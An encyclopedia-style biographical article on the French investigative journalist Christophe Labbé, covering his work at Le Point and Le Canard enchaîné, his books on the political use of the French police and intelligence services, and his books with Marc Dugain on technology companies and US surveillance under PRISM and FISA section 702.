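# Christophe Labbé, French investigative journalist and co-author of "L'homme nu"

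## Labbé's career at Le Point and Le Canard enchaîné

Christophe Labbé, born in 1967, is a French investigative journalist who writes about the police and the domestic intelligence services. With the novelist Marc Dugain, he has also published essays on the power of the large technology companies, beginning with *L'homme nu* (2016). His training, his first jobs and the year he joined *Le Point*, a weekly news magazine, are undocumented, but he was signing investigations there by January 2004. He left in the summer of 2016 and that autumn joined *Le Canard enchaîné*, a satirical weekly that also does investigative reporting. Book notices often still present him as a journalist at *Le Point*.

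### The two weeklies

*Le Point* belongs to the billionaire François Pinault. Claude Imbert and a few other well-known journalists founded it in 1972, according to *La directrice adjointe du «Point» est licenciée pour «motif inavouable»* (Mauduit, 2017), an investigation for the news site Mediapart that is also the main account of Labbé's departure. Mauduit thought the magazine had drifted from the centre to compete with *Valeurs actuelles*, a weekly well to the right. The Restructuring events database, which records large job cuts across the European Union, classes *Le Point* as political and conservative. Like most news magazines, it depends on sales and advertising, and money has been short. Sales were already falling in 2017, and in April 2025 the magazine announced 58 job cuts, 32 among permanent staff and 26 among freelancers. SGLCE-CGT (2025), a print and publishing union, protested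 that the plan would close the proofreading desk, which management justified partly by the use of artificial intelligence.

*Le Canard enchaîné* dates from September 1915. It takes no advertising and is funded almost entirely by its readers, according to Tsailari's HuffPost Greece profile, *Le Canard enchaîné* (2026). Surf Wiki's *Le Canard enchaîné*, a copy of the encyclopedia entry, gives a weekly circulation of 340,000 in 2018 and lists the publisher as Les Éditions Maréchal and the owner as Michel Gaillard. Gaillard no longer runs the paper. He and other former directors have been in a dispute with one of its reporters, Christophe Nobili, who revealed an alleged fictitious job there. They sued him over an interview about the affair and lost on appeal in October 2025, according to *Canard Enchaîné* (2025), a note from SNJ-CGT, the journalists' union that Nobili represents at the paper.

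The difference in ownership and funding matters because the dispute after Labbé's move was about whether a journalist could lose her job at a magazine owned by one magnate because another was displeased.

### Place Beauvau and the intelligence services

Much of Labbé's work concerns the Interior Ministry, which French journalists call "Beauvau" after its address on Place Beauvau in Paris. They similarly call the prime minister's office "Matignon", according to Sortiraparis' *Can you visit the Ministry of the Interior?* The ministry occupies the Hôtel de Beauvau, an eighteenth-century mansion that the state bought in 1859. It has been there since 1861, as it told a deputy in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 4019*.

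For decades the ministry had two separate police intelligence services. The Renseignements généraux (RG) grew out of a brigade that Célestin Hennion created in 1907, and gathered political, social and economic information for the government. A 1967 decree also had them check travellers at the borders and monitor casinos and racecourses. The Direction de la surveillance du territoire (DST), which dates from November 1944, hunted foreign spies, especially during the Cold War, and later also worked against terrorism and the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This account follows the official history published by the DGSI, the service that now does most of this work.

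The government merged the two on 1 July 2008, early in Nicolas Sarkozy's presidency, to form the Direction centrale du renseignement intérieur (DCRI), which took over all of the DST and most of the RG's staff. The ministry listed the DCRI's four tasks in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 25364*: countering espionage and foreign interference, fighting terrorism, protecting French economic interests, and analysing violent subversive movements. The RG's remaining work, reporting on institutional, economic and social life, went to a new branch of the public-security police. According to *Brève histoire des renseignements généraux (RG)*, a history from AASSDN, an association of former members of the special services, the RG had lost one of their most contentious functions before the merger: monitoring political parties' activities and internal workings.

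Didier Julia, the deputy who drew that answer from the ministry, belonged to Sarkozy's own party but was uneasy about the merger. He pointed out that rival services watch one another, which makes it harder to bury a file, and asked whether a single authority running them all and reporting straight to the Élysée might put the presidency beyond the reach of judges. The ministry replied that the foreign and military services and the judicial police's anti-terrorist branch would stay outside the merger. It also listed the bodies that would oversee the DCRI, including a parliamentary delegation that a law of October 2007 had set up. Julia's worry is close to the subject of *L'espion du président* (2012), which Labbé wrote with two colleagues about the DCRI's first head, Bernard Squarcini. In 2014 the government turned the DCRI into the DGSI, placed it directly under the interior minister and gave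 it more say over its own budget and recruitment.

### Investigations at Le Point

Labbé's regular partners at the magazine were Olivia Recasens, who had worked there since about 2000, and Jean-Michel Décugis. The three wrote the book *Place Beauvau* (2006). Their 2004 reporting on cycling left more records than their other work from that period.

In January 2004, a judicial investigation into doping in the Cofidis cycling team was under way. On 22 January, *Le Point* ran an article by Labbé, Décugis and Recasens quoting transcripts of telephone calls the drugs squad had tapped. A second article by the same three, which Courthouse News dates to the same month, disclosed a list of illicit substances. The sports daily *L'Équipe* also published articles on the case. French law keeps such investigations secret, and the authorities looked for the leak. They searched both newsrooms and the homes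 of five journalists, including Labbé, and seized hard drives and documents. The Local reports that the authorities released the journalists for lack of evidence.

The five reporters took France to the European Court of Human Rights in 2007. In *Affaire Ressiot et autres c. France* (June 2012), the judges held unanimously that the searches had violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. They found France's reasons relevant but insufficient. According to the court's press release, reproduced by Doping.nl, the measures were out of proportion to their aim, given society's interest in a free press. France had lost a similar case, *Martin and Others*, that April, as the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin noted. The judgment vindicated the reporters on the protection of sources, but the judges did not need to decide whether the reporters' conclusions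 about Cofidis were right.

Labbé brought another application to the European Court of Human Rights, this time with Mélanie Delattre and Franz-Olivier Giesbert, who ran *Le Point* until January 2014. The court ruled on it in *Giesbert et autres c. France (no 2)* in December 2024, more than eight years after Labbé had left the magazine.

### The departure in 2016

By the spring of 2016, relations between Labbé and the management of *Le Point* were very tense, and according to Mauduit, the whole newsroom knew why. The magazine's investigative reporters complained that some of their stories had not been published. Several considered invoking the conscience clause, a provision of French law that lets journalists resign with severance pay when their paper's editorial line changes markedly. Labbé left the magazine that summer.

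Mauduit does not claim that Labbé himself used the clause, and he names none of the stories that management supposedly held back. His sources at the magazine all insisted on anonymity. Their account has some support: in a February 2017 statement, the magazine's union sections called a recent wave of resignations a sign of malaise. This is evidence of an unhappy newsroom, but it does not show that anyone suppressed a particular investigation, or why.

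### The Bolloré article and the dismissal of Olivia Recasens

On 14 December 2016, *Le Canard* published an investigation by Labbé into the relationship between Vincent Bolloré and his confessor. Bolloré is a Breton billionaire who had recently imposed his authority on the television channel Canal+. The confessor, Gabriel Grimaud, was an ultra-traditionalist priest and a leading figure in the religious association Mater Amoris.

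Recasens was by then deputy editor of *Le Point*. On 13 December its director, Étienne Gernelle, congratulated her in front of witnesses on a cover story about the French secret services. On the morning of the 15th he summoned her by text message to a café, where he accused her of passing information to *Le Canard* and of writing an anonymous note that had turned up in an office printer the previous spring. The note, about eight lines long, gave brief details about some of the magazine's journalists and their career plans. She denied everything and said she had not known the note existed. Gernelle gave her until three that afternoon either to admit writing the note and accept a demotion or to resign. She refused, and refused again when he called her back to the café.

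The formal procedure began the next day. At an interview on 22 December, Gernelle extended the deadline for his offer to 5 January. She could become head of the science section if she confessed; otherwise he would dismiss her for gross misconduct. At a second interview, on 16 January, he dropped the matter of leaks to *Le Canard* and conceded that the note was the only charge. The staff representative present asked to see the note, but Gernelle declined. A letter dated 20 January 2017 ended her employment without notice or severance pay.

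Her lawyer, Olivier Bluche, told Mauduit that the magazine could not admit its real motive. Recasens was Labbé's partner, and Bluche thought management had very probably acted in reprisal for the Bolloré article. He could see no other explanation for why the director had praised her on a Tuesday and tried to make her resign that Thursday. Bluche argued that if Gernelle had held a real grievance, he would have followed the labour code from the start instead of issuing ultimatums in a café. Mauduit added that Gernelle and the magazine's editor, Sébastien Le Fol, were close to Vincent Bolloré's son Yannick, and that *Le Point* had been the only French press title to applaud the shake-up at Canal+.

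The SNJ and SNJ-CGT union sections issued a joint statement on 15 February. They condemned a "witch hunt" and said, without prejudging any court decision, that the magazine had dismissed a journalist on very questionable evidence. They also complained of malicious rumours about Recasens, inside and outside the magazine, that repeated management's case against her. Staff delegates had earlier asked Gernelle to open an inquiry into what they saw as harassment of her. French labour law obliges an employer to act on such a request, but according to Mauduit, Gernelle did nothing.

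In a scornful reply to Mediapart, Gernelle said that he never discussed individual cases and that the magazine had followed the procedure perfectly. He called the Bolloré theory a conspiracy theory and asked Mauduit whether he had one about 11 September as well. He said he knew Yannick Bolloré, as he knew many company heads, because knowing them was part of a journalist's job. He also volunteered that Le Fol sat on the jury of a Breton literary prize that Vincent Bolloré funds.

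The timing is the strongest point in favour of the retaliation theory. Gernelle first said the note had been known since the spring, which would make it odd to treat it as an emergency months later, though he subsequently said he had learned of it only the day before the café meeting. Nobody has produced a message, a call or a witness to show that Bolloré or anyone around him complained to *Le Point*, and the account of the café meeting rests largely on a record that Recasens wrote herself and sent to management. Gernelle never answered it, which Mauduit reads as tacit confirmation, but an employer expecting litigation might have stayed silent on legal advice.

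Gernelle may instead have been angry about a suspected informant in his newsroom, with no thought of pleasing Bolloré. The dates fit this too, and his complaint on 15 December included leaks to *Le Canard*, which Labbé had just joined. Mauduit also suggests that Labbé's quarrel with management and his departure may have already weakened Recasens's position, at a magazine where interest in investigative work was declining. He thinks this could have combined with the first explanation. The public record does not establish which explanation is right, and no court ruling on the dismissal has come to light.

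### At Le Canard since 2016

Labbé's later work at *Le Canard* is harder to trace than his years at *Le Point*. The online bookseller Readzis lists him and Didier Hassoux as journalists at the paper in an author note to *Bienvenue Place Beauvau*, a book they wrote with Recasens. The blurb beside it mentions the approaching end of a presidential term, meaning François Hollande's, so the note probably dates from early 2017 and is weak evidence for where Labbé works in 2026. No recent dated article under his name and no report that he has left have surfaced. He most likely still works there, but the last firm date for him at the paper is the winter of the Bolloré article.

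## The three books on the French police and domestic intelligence

Between 2006 and 2017, Labbé and Olivia Recasens wrote three books on the police and domestic intelligence, all for the Paris publisher Robert Laffont. Jean-Michel Décugis co-wrote the first, and Didier Hassoux, a reporter at *Le Canard enchaîné*, co-wrote the other two. All three are about the political use of the police, and each appeared towards the end of a presidential term. Opposition politicians cited the second within a week of publication and the third before it went on sale.

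### Place Beauvau (2006)

*Place Beauvau* (2006), by Recasens, Décugis and Labbé, is subtitled *La face cachée de la police* ("the hidden face of the police"). The 407-page book covers the Interior Ministry, including ministers' political use of the police and the manipulation of the press. Nicolas Sarkozy was interior minister at the time. In its summary, the publisher promised explosive revelations and "exceptional" testimony but did not name a witness or specify an accusation. It also said that investigative journalists were taking on the "fortress" of the ministry for the first time.

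The book seems to have drawn on earlier books about police secrets as well as on its own witnesses. A *Bibliographie sommaire* that almost certainly comes from it (it starts on page 407, where a library record places the bibliography) lists 25 earlier titles. Three are about Charles Pasqua, a Gaullist who was twice interior minister. Others are about Corsican crime bosses, and in one, Patrick Rougelet calls the RG a "scandal machine".

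*Place Beauvau* had much less visible public impact than the later books. No lawsuit over it or reply from the ministry has come to light, so its claims were never publicly tested in the way the next book's were.

### L'espion du président (2012)

Recasens, Hassoux and Labbé (2012) made a more pointed accusation in *L'espion du président*, published on 19 January 2012, three months before Sarkozy stood for re-election. The subtitle referred to the DCRI, under Sarkozy's close ally Squarcini, as "Sarkozy's political police". According to Salvi's Mediapart article *MPs table questions over French 'President's Spy' revelations*, the book alleged that the DCRI protected the presidency from critical reporting, notably through illegal surveillance of computers, emails and telephone calls.

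Their best witness was Joël Bouchité, a former head of the RG who later became Sarkozy's security adviser and who spoke under his own name. In an interview printed in the book, he said that Squarcini had kept "lorry-loads of archives", notably on political figures and journalists. Bouchité is hard to dismiss as a political opponent, since he had worked for the president whom the book accuses. But the service he had led lost its independence in the merger, which may have coloured his view of Squarcini, who took over. Keeping old files on journalists is also less serious than tapping their phones, though still troubling.

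The following week, three Socialist deputies, Jean-Jacques Urvoas, Delphine Batho and Olivier Dussopt, asked the government what had become of 50,000 RG files on the press and politicians. They also asked whether the DCRI had a special operations group of about 15 officers, and whether its teams tapped phones and intercepted emails illegally. The interior minister, Claude Guéant, was away receiving the president of Ivory Coast, so a junior minister, Philippe Richert, answered for him. Richert called the book a work of "polemical violence" and its allegations an intolerable slur on public servants. He added that the government needed no moral lessons, alluding to the 1980s, when a unit at the Élysée under the Socialist president François Mitterrand tapped the phones of journalists and celebrities.

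Dussopt then repeated all three questions, and Richert replied by complaining of a "manhunt" orchestrated by the media and politicians, as the Assemblée nationale's *Question au Gouvernement n° 3886* records. His one rebuttal was that investigators had checked a recent claim that a service had looked into a candidate's partner and had found nothing to support it. He was apparently referring to Valérie Trierweiler, the partner of the Socialist candidate François Hollande. But the magazine *L'Express* had made that claim about Paris police intelligence officers, according to The Connexion's *Spying claims put pressure on Sarkozy*, so the rebuttal, even if correct, concerned a different service from the one Dussopt had asked about.

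His silence on the three questions proves little, since governments rarely discuss the structure of a secret service. Dussopt had also set an awkward standard by asking for proof that the allegations were false, if they were. Urvoas made a stronger complaint, saying that no law governed the DCRI's work and that deputies could not even visit its headquarters in Levallois-Perret, because the agency could invoke defence secrecy against them and against judges. If Urvoas was right, the parliamentary delegation that the ministry had cited to Julia as a safeguard gave deputies no way to check a claim such as the one about the 15 officers.

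No defamation ruling on *L'espion du président* has come to light, for or against the authors.

### Gérard Davet's phone records

The best-documented case of the DCRI acting against a journalist was already public when the book appeared. By the summer of 2010, a family dispute over the fortune of Liliane Bettencourt, the L'Oréal heiress, had grown into a scandal about the funding of Sarkozy's party, the UMP. That summer, Gérard Davet of *Le Monde* obtained a detailed account of a witness's private testimony to a prosecutor, which implicated Éric Woerth, the labour minister and a former UMP treasurer. Woerth denied wrongdoing.

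That September, *Le Monde* accused the DCRI of illegally obtaining Davet's phone records to find his source. The service suspected a senior official at the justice ministry, who was soon given a new post in French Guiana. According to The Independent's *Sarkozy accused of using Watergate-style tricks to muzzle the French press*, *Le Monde* said the president's office had used the DCRI like a "cabinet noir", a secret group in government that uses police or judicial information for political ends.

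Ministers ridiculed the story. "The DCRI is not the Stasi," Brice Hortefeux, then interior minister, told the National Assembly. A year later his successor, Guéant, confirmed that the service had requisitioned the records to trace a leak, as The Irish Times' *Surveillance, spies and Sarkozy* recounts. In October 2011 a judge charged Squarcini with violating the secrecy of a journalist's sources and illegally obtaining information. Guéant and the prime minister, François Fillon, stood by him. According to Mediapart's summary of his defence, Squarcini said he had acted in the national interest. In April 2014 a Paris court convicted him of unlawfully collecting Davet's data and fined him €8,000.

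This case comes closer to the book's thesis than anything else that has emerged about Squarcini. The intelligence service pursued a reporter's source in an affair that threatened the president's party, and the government first mocked the claim, then had to confirm its central fact. But phone records show whom a person called and when, not what was said, so the affair does not confirm that the DCRI listened to journalists' conversations or read their emails. It also provides no evidence about the alleged group of 15 officers.

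It did not settle Sarkozy's own role either. The Élysée denied any involvement, and Davet told *The Irish Times* he could believe the denial. He was certain Sarkozy had ordered an end to the Bettencourt leaks, but he did not think the president had asked anyone to monitor a particular telephone. That autumn, thieves also took laptops from Davet's home, Mediapart's offices and a journalist at *Le Point*. The timing made many people suspicious, but a year later the police had found no trace of the culprits.

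### The LVMH trial

Squarcini received a far heavier sentence on 7 March 2025, when a Paris court convicted him of using public resources to benefit the luxury group LVMH. He had gone on trial the previous November with nine other men. He faced 11 charges, including influence peddling and misuse of public funds (Fortune, 2024). The charges covered both his years running the DCRI and his later work in the private sector (Prakash, 2024).

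While still in office, Squarcini had used the service to identify a blackmailer targeting LVMH's chairman, Bernard Arnault. He testified that he had ordered the operation in France's national interest, to protect Arnault and his group, according to Mediapart's *Former French spy chief guilty over illicit operations for LVMH*. He had used the same argument about Davet's phone records, and the court rejected it.

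The other conduct came after he left the DCRI and set up his own security firm, when LVMH paid him €2 million. He sent a "mole" to spy for three years on François Ruffin, a left-wing activist who ran the magazine *Fakir* and is now a member of parliament. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the court also found Squarcini complicit in illegal surveillance of Ruffin and the *Fakir* team while they planned to disrupt an LVMH shareholder meeting. They were also preparing *Merci Patron*, a satirical documentary about Arnault. Some of this was public before the trial, because two Mediapart reporters, Arfi and Pascariello, had published recordings from police taps on Squarcini's phone in 2013, including material on LVMH's wish to "infiltrate" an independent magazine.

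The court sentenced Squarcini to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and fined him €200,000. It also barred him from intelligence and advisory work for five years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Former French spy chief sentenced to four years in influence-peddling trial* (2025). The Express Tribune's *Ex-French intelligence chief convicted of providing illegal services to LVMH* (2025) reported that he was to serve the other two years at home with an electronic bracelet, and that his lawyer said he planned to appeal. No appeal ruling has come to light, so the conviction may not be final. LVMH was not on trial because it had paid €10 million in 2021 to avoid prosecution. Arnault testified that he had known nothing of the scheme.

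Most of the verdict concerns a company's private interests, so it does not prove that *L'espion du président* was right about Squarcini. Ruffin was a political activist, but Squarcini was watching him for a paying client, when he no longer ran a state service. Of the reported findings, only the hunt for the blackmailer involved the DCRI under his command, and the beneficiary was a billionaire. The hunt is relevant to one part of the book's case because it shows that the head of the service could put its officers to work for an outsider, as one would expect if oversight was as weak as Urvoas said. The reported findings do not include any surveillance of journalists on Sarkozy's behalf.

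### Bienvenue Place Beauvau (2017)

*Bienvenue place Beauvau* (Recasens, Hassoux and Labbé, 2017) covers the police under Hollande, who had beaten Sarkozy in 2012. Labbé and Hassoux were by then colleagues at *Le Canard*. According to the publisher's summary, reproduced by Readzis, Hollande and his ministers tried to use the police politically because they had neither the will nor the power to reform them. The summary also mentions the influence of the far-right Front National among police officers, the influence of Freemasons on careers, the left's dealings with Corsican mafia networks, and a "merciless" war between intelligence services. Labbé and his co-authors say they spent several years on the book, interviewed hundreds of people, from ministers and police chiefs to officers on the beat, and went through highly confidential files.

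One question in the summary is whether the president has a cabinet noir. The book's answer is ambiguous. According to the book, Hollande profited from a network of allies in the intelligence and financial agencies and from a "complex mechanism" for orchestrating judicial investigations of prominent conservatives, but "it is impossible to provide formal proof" of a secret bureau. Both statements appear in an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, *French president denounces rival's claims of dirty tricks*.

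Georges Fenech, a deputy from the conservative party Les Républicains, had already raised the suspicion in October 2016, when he read passages from another book in the National Assembly. In that book, two *Le Monde* journalists, one of them Davet, recounted their conversations with Hollande. According to them, Hollande had put a trusted man in charge of the justice ministry's criminal affairs department, which legally receives sensitive information from case files, so he could learn about certain investigations without influencing them. Fenech asked the justice minister to guarantee that no cabinet noir linked the Élysée to his ministry.

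Urvoas, who had demanded answers about the DCRI in 2012, was now justice minister. He replied that a 2013 law forbade the government to give instructions in individual cases, and that the right had voted against it. Opposition deputies shouted that this was not the question, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question au Gouvernement n° 4252*. They had a point, because Fenech had also asked about information passed up to ministers, which a ban on instructions to prosecutors does not stop.

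### François Fillon and the cabinet noir

François Fillon, the conservative candidate for president, was the favourite until January 2017, when *Le Canard* reported that his wife Penelope had received large sums of public money as his parliamentary assistant for work she had allegedly not done. By March, judges had placed him under formal investigation for misuse of public funds. On 23 March, he told the television channel France 2 that the new book had exposed the people behind his troubles. "If we are looking for a cabinet noir, we found the cabinet noir," he said, and he called for an investigation.

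Fillon also said the book, which he described as by "journalists who are far from being my friends", showed that Hollande had received the contents of wiretaps from judicial investigations, which would be illegal. He accused the president of spying on the finance ministry and on Manuel Valls, Hollande's former prime minister, as Mediapart's *Hollande slams Fillon claims he runs secret cell* reported.

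The authors said that Fillon had oversimplified their findings. Hassoux denied his account the same day, judging by a *Le Figaro* headline listed in WordDisk's *Didier Hassoux*. The authors were right that Fillon had presented a suspicion they could not prove as a discovery. But their book describes a "mechanism" for orchestrating investigations of conservatives, which gave his claim considerable support. He exaggerated their certainty more than he changed what they were arguing.

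His use of them was also odd. He suspected the cabinet noir of feeding stories to the press, above all to *Le Canard*, where two of the three authors worked. If the government really had given the paper its story about Penelope Fillon, he was relying on colleagues of the people who received the leak.

Hollande condemned the allegations as false. Asked on the radio whether he had a cabinet noir, he played on the word "cabinet", which also means a minister's or president's staff. "There is a cabinet, thankfully, that works," he said, in The Local's translation, and insisted he had never interfered with the courts. The Élysée added that the only scandal concerned an individual who had to answer to the justice system. Urvoas's Ministry of Justice had responded on the night of the interview. Its *Communiqué de presse du garde des Sceaux* (2017) called Fillon's claims baseless and listed six measures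 on judicial independence and transparency that he had opposed, starting with the 2013 law.

These replies dealt mostly with the charge that Hollande had steered investigations, and less with how much he knew about them. Even a president who cannot give orders to a prosecutor may gain from learning early of a rival's difficulties, for instance by having someone pass the information to a newspaper. Nobody has shown that Hollande did this to Fillon. French courts later convicted Fillon over his wife's employment, so the accusation was much more than a smear, but the convictions do not show who first told *Le Canard* about it.

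Gérard Larcher, the president of the Senate and a member of Fillon's party, said he believed only in facts and had no way to verify the claim, Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported. But other leading Republicans, including Valérie Pécresse and Luc Chatel, began legal action against the executive based on the book. A columnist in the same newspaper thought the book had badly damaged Hollande's claim to run an "exemplary Republic". He also pointed out that Hollande was not standing again and that no court could rule before the first round on 23 April. The outcome of the complaint is unclear, and no inquiry has published a finding that a cabinet noir existed.

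### Evidence from insiders

For all three books, the authors found people inside the police, the intelligence services and ministers' offices, collected their accounts over a long period, and added whatever documents those people would show them. Bouchité went on the record, but many others did not, and they had good reason. The official suspected of helping Davet ended up in French Guiana, and Labbé had seen the risk himself in the Cofidis searches.

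Readers cannot judge the motives of anonymous witnesses, which is a particular problem with police sources. *Bienvenue Place Beauvau* describes intelligence services fighting one another, and the people interviewed for it included members of those services. An officer in a losing faction may know a great deal about the winners and may also want to hurt them. Hundreds of interviews help only if the people interviewed knew things independently, since ten officers at a headquarters can all repeat the same rumour. Labbé and his co-authors presumably took all this into account, but readers cannot do so without knowing who is speaking.

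Investigators with legal powers that journalists lack gathered firmer evidence about Squarcini. *Le Monde*'s complaint led to a judicial investigation of the Davet affair, and the police recorded Squarcini's telephone calls in 2013. No comparable evidence has emerged for the DCRI's alleged 15-man group or for the mechanism that Hollande's allies supposedly used against conservatives. Both claims still rest mainly on the authors' word and on sources whom outsiders cannot question.

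## The books with Marc Dugain on the power of technology companies

Labbé's two books with the novelist Marc Dugain are about American technology companies rather than the French police. *L'homme nu* ("the naked man") came out in 2016, a year before the last of the police books, and *L'homme sans contact* ("the contactless man") in November 2022. Surveillance is still the subject, but the accusation is much bigger than the one in *L'espion du président*, that one French service spied on journalists. *L'homme nu* accuses some of the world's largest companies of building a dictatorship with American intelligence.

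### The partnership with Dugain

Dugain was born in Senegal in 1957 and worked in finance before he turned to fiction. His first novel, *La Chambre des officiers* (1999), is set in the First World War and was made into a successful film. He was interested in secret services long before he worked with Labbé. *La Malédiction d'Edgar* (2005) is a novel about J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for almost half a century and kept files on politicians. Dugain also wrote the preface to Bat, Vadillo and Le Page's *Les espions français parlent* (2011), a collection of archives and testimony from the French secret services.

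Labbé had by then been reporting on French intelligence for years, so he and Dugain had an obvious shared interest. It is unclear how they met, who proposed *L'homme nu* or who wrote which parts. The French defence ministry's library lists Dugain as the author and Labbé under "other authors", but it lists the co-authors of the 2011 volume in the same way, so the listing doesn't show who did more of the work. Robert Laffont, which published the police books, published the first edition jointly with Plon. The 2017 Pocket paperback is a reprint.

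### The argument of L'homme nu

According to the publisher's summary, Dugain and Labbé's *L'homme nu* (2017) starts its argument with the billions of pieces of information that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon collect about people's lives through the internet, smartphones and connected objects (everyday devices that send data over a network). The book calls this collection espionage, and it uses the term "the big data" for the companies as well as for the data they collect.

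This espionage rests on a "secret pact" between the companies and the United States intelligence apparatus, the most formidable on the planet. Together they are creating a "mutant power" that aims to remake humanity. The companies consider democracy and its universal values obsolete. The result is a new kind of dictatorship, which Labbé and Dugain call Big Mother and think far more terrifying than Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Big Brother's subjects obey out of fear, whereas Big Mother looks after people, who hand over their data in return for comfort and service.

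Nobody seriously disputes that the companies collect data on this scale, since their business depends on it. The claim that there is a pact is also factual, but it is much harder to prove because it requires evidence of an agreement, which the summary does not give. The summary also contains no proposed remedy.

The claim about democracy concerns what the people who run these companies believe, and their beliefs differ. Some evidence supports it. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook who sat on its board for years, wrote in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. *Seeing like Big Tech* (Tréguer, 2019), a study of the companies' dealings with security agencies, traces their culture to a "counter-culture libertarianism". But a libertarian may distrust the state without wanting to abolish elections. This culture also fits poorly with the book's argument, because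 people who dislike government are unlikely partners for a spy agency. Tréguer describes the companies as relative outsiders to the security world, whose entry into it involved intense power struggles.

### PRISM and the "secret pact"

The best evidence for a pact was already public when the book appeared. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, gave journalists many of the agency's internal documents. Among them was a slide presentation on PRISM, a programme for obtaining emails, photographs, videos and other stored data from nine American internet companies. One slide described this as collection "directly from the servers" of the companies. The nine included Google, Apple and Facebook, but not Amazon, the fourth company in the summary of *L'homme nu*.

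Google and Facebook said they gave the government no direct access to their servers, and Apple said it had never heard of PRISM. These denials could be true even though the NSA was getting the data. A company that receives an order for one person's emails and sends copies to the government has not given it direct access to its servers, and has no reason to know what the agency calls the programme.

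The legal basis for PRISM was section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains the procedure. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification to a special court, setting out how the agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. The targets must be foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States. If the court approves the certification, the government can direct companies to help for up to a year, without a separate court order for each target. A company can challenge a directive before the same court. If the company loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt.

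None of this requires a company's agreement. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman and his co-authors are severe critics of the NSA, and compare some of its methods to those of the East German Stasi. Yet they describe PRISM as a way of forcing companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple to pass on data without their customers' knowledge. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with a directive under the law that preceded section 702, and gave in only after the special court had ruled against it and the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The NSA also acted without the companies' knowledge. Another document in Snowden's collection, "Google Cloud Exploitation", includes a sketch of the point where the public internet meets Google's internal network, where users' data was then unencrypted. The NSA would have had little need to look for a way in if Google had been a willing partner.

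Other evidence is more favourable to Dugain and Labbé. According to documents that Tréguer cites, before 2013 the NSA spent $250 million a year working with technology companies to make commercial software, especially encryption, easier for it to exploit. That is much closer to a secret pact than PRISM is, although the figure does not show which companies took part or how much they knew. In 2015, a White House memo on encryption also considered asking companies for "voluntary assistance", possibly in private to avoid bad publicity. Amazon willingly became a supplier to American intelligence in 2013, when it won a $600 million contract to provide computing services to the CIA, but newspapers reported on that contract at the time.

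The law contains something like a bargain, though the government set the terms and companies could not opt out. Other American laws let customers sue a company that improperly discloses their communications. Section 702 protected companies from such suits when they obeyed a directive, so complying was safer than refusing.

After Snowden's disclosures, the companies fought surveillance more openly by extending encryption, going to court and lobbying for limits. In early 2016, Apple refused to help the FBI bypass the encryption on an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. Tréguer thinks the press exaggerated the importance of such clashes. Several companies left strong encryption off by default, as Facebook did with Messenger. WhatsApp encrypts messages by default, but the company can still see who is communicating with whom and when. It can use this information for advertising,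 and police can demand it.

Tréguer thinks the relationship is too varied to describe in a single word. Companies are more likely to resist when they depend on users' trust, fear competitors or have been through a human rights scandal. They are more likely to cooperate when they want public contracts, fear new regulation or face criminal penalties. These pressures explain companies' behavior better than a pact does, because the same company can fight one request and quietly grant the next. They also explain why cooperation grew even as the disputes became more public. Google handed over data on 14,000 accounts under American foreign-intelligence law in the first half of 2013, and on more than 48,500 in the first half of 2017.

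### Section 702 since June 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The special court reportedly approved a new certification in March, and directives issued under that certification stay in force until it expires. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day as 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, which requires showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

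The lapse was an unplanned test of the idea of a pact. Just before it, McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that some lawmakers feared companies would challenge the orders in court and stop supplying intelligence while the case went on. People on all sides of the debate thought such challenges would probably fail, partly because the law keeps both the directives and the companies' protection from lawsuits in force. The lawmakers would have had little reason to worry if the companies were committed allies of the agencies, so they evidently thought that at least some were cooperating because they had to.

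The programme is nonetheless large, and its reach has grown since *L'homme nu* appeared. An article on the privacy site anoni.net, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages from anyone who writes to a target, so they hold data on many more people. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) complained that a law of April 2024 had vastly widened the range of American companies and organisations that the government can compel to help. This surveillance still differs from the kind with which the book's argument begins, because the agencies must first pick a person under section 702, whereas the companies gather data on nearly all their users.

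Congress is debating whether to renew the law and whether to require a warrant before officials search the collected material for Americans' communications. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long opposed the law in its present form, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill. The proposed warrant rule would protect only Americans, so French readers of *L'homme nu* would gain little from it.

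### Whether "dictatorship" is the right word

The obvious objection to the word "dictatorship" is that people choose these services and can close a Facebook account without being punished. Governments can also regulate the companies, whereas dictators do not normally have to obey laws passed by the people they rule. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, the year *L'homme nu* came out, and two more laws, on digital markets and digital services, in September and October 2022, just before *L'homme sans contact*.

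Big Mother is partly an answer to the point about choice. If control works through comfort, the fact that people use a service willingly does not prove that they are free. The argument has some merit, since someone who accepts free maps in exchange for a record of their movements rarely thinks about what a stranger could learn from it. But if both refusing a service and enjoying it count as evidence of oppression, nothing users do could ever count against the theory.

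A more useful question is how hard these companies would be to leave. A speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing, held after Donald Trump's re-election, said that the large technology companies had become the "private government" of the digital world. The speaker defended the word "government" by saying that these companies run infrastructure rather than sell consumer products. A person can give up a social network with some inconvenience, but a hospital that keeps its records on a company's servers cannot leave so easily, and its patients were never asked. "Private government" seems a better term than "dictatorship" for this kind of power because it allows that a public authority could take some of it back. The speaker blamed a deliberate American policy of letting the companies grow without national or international constraints.

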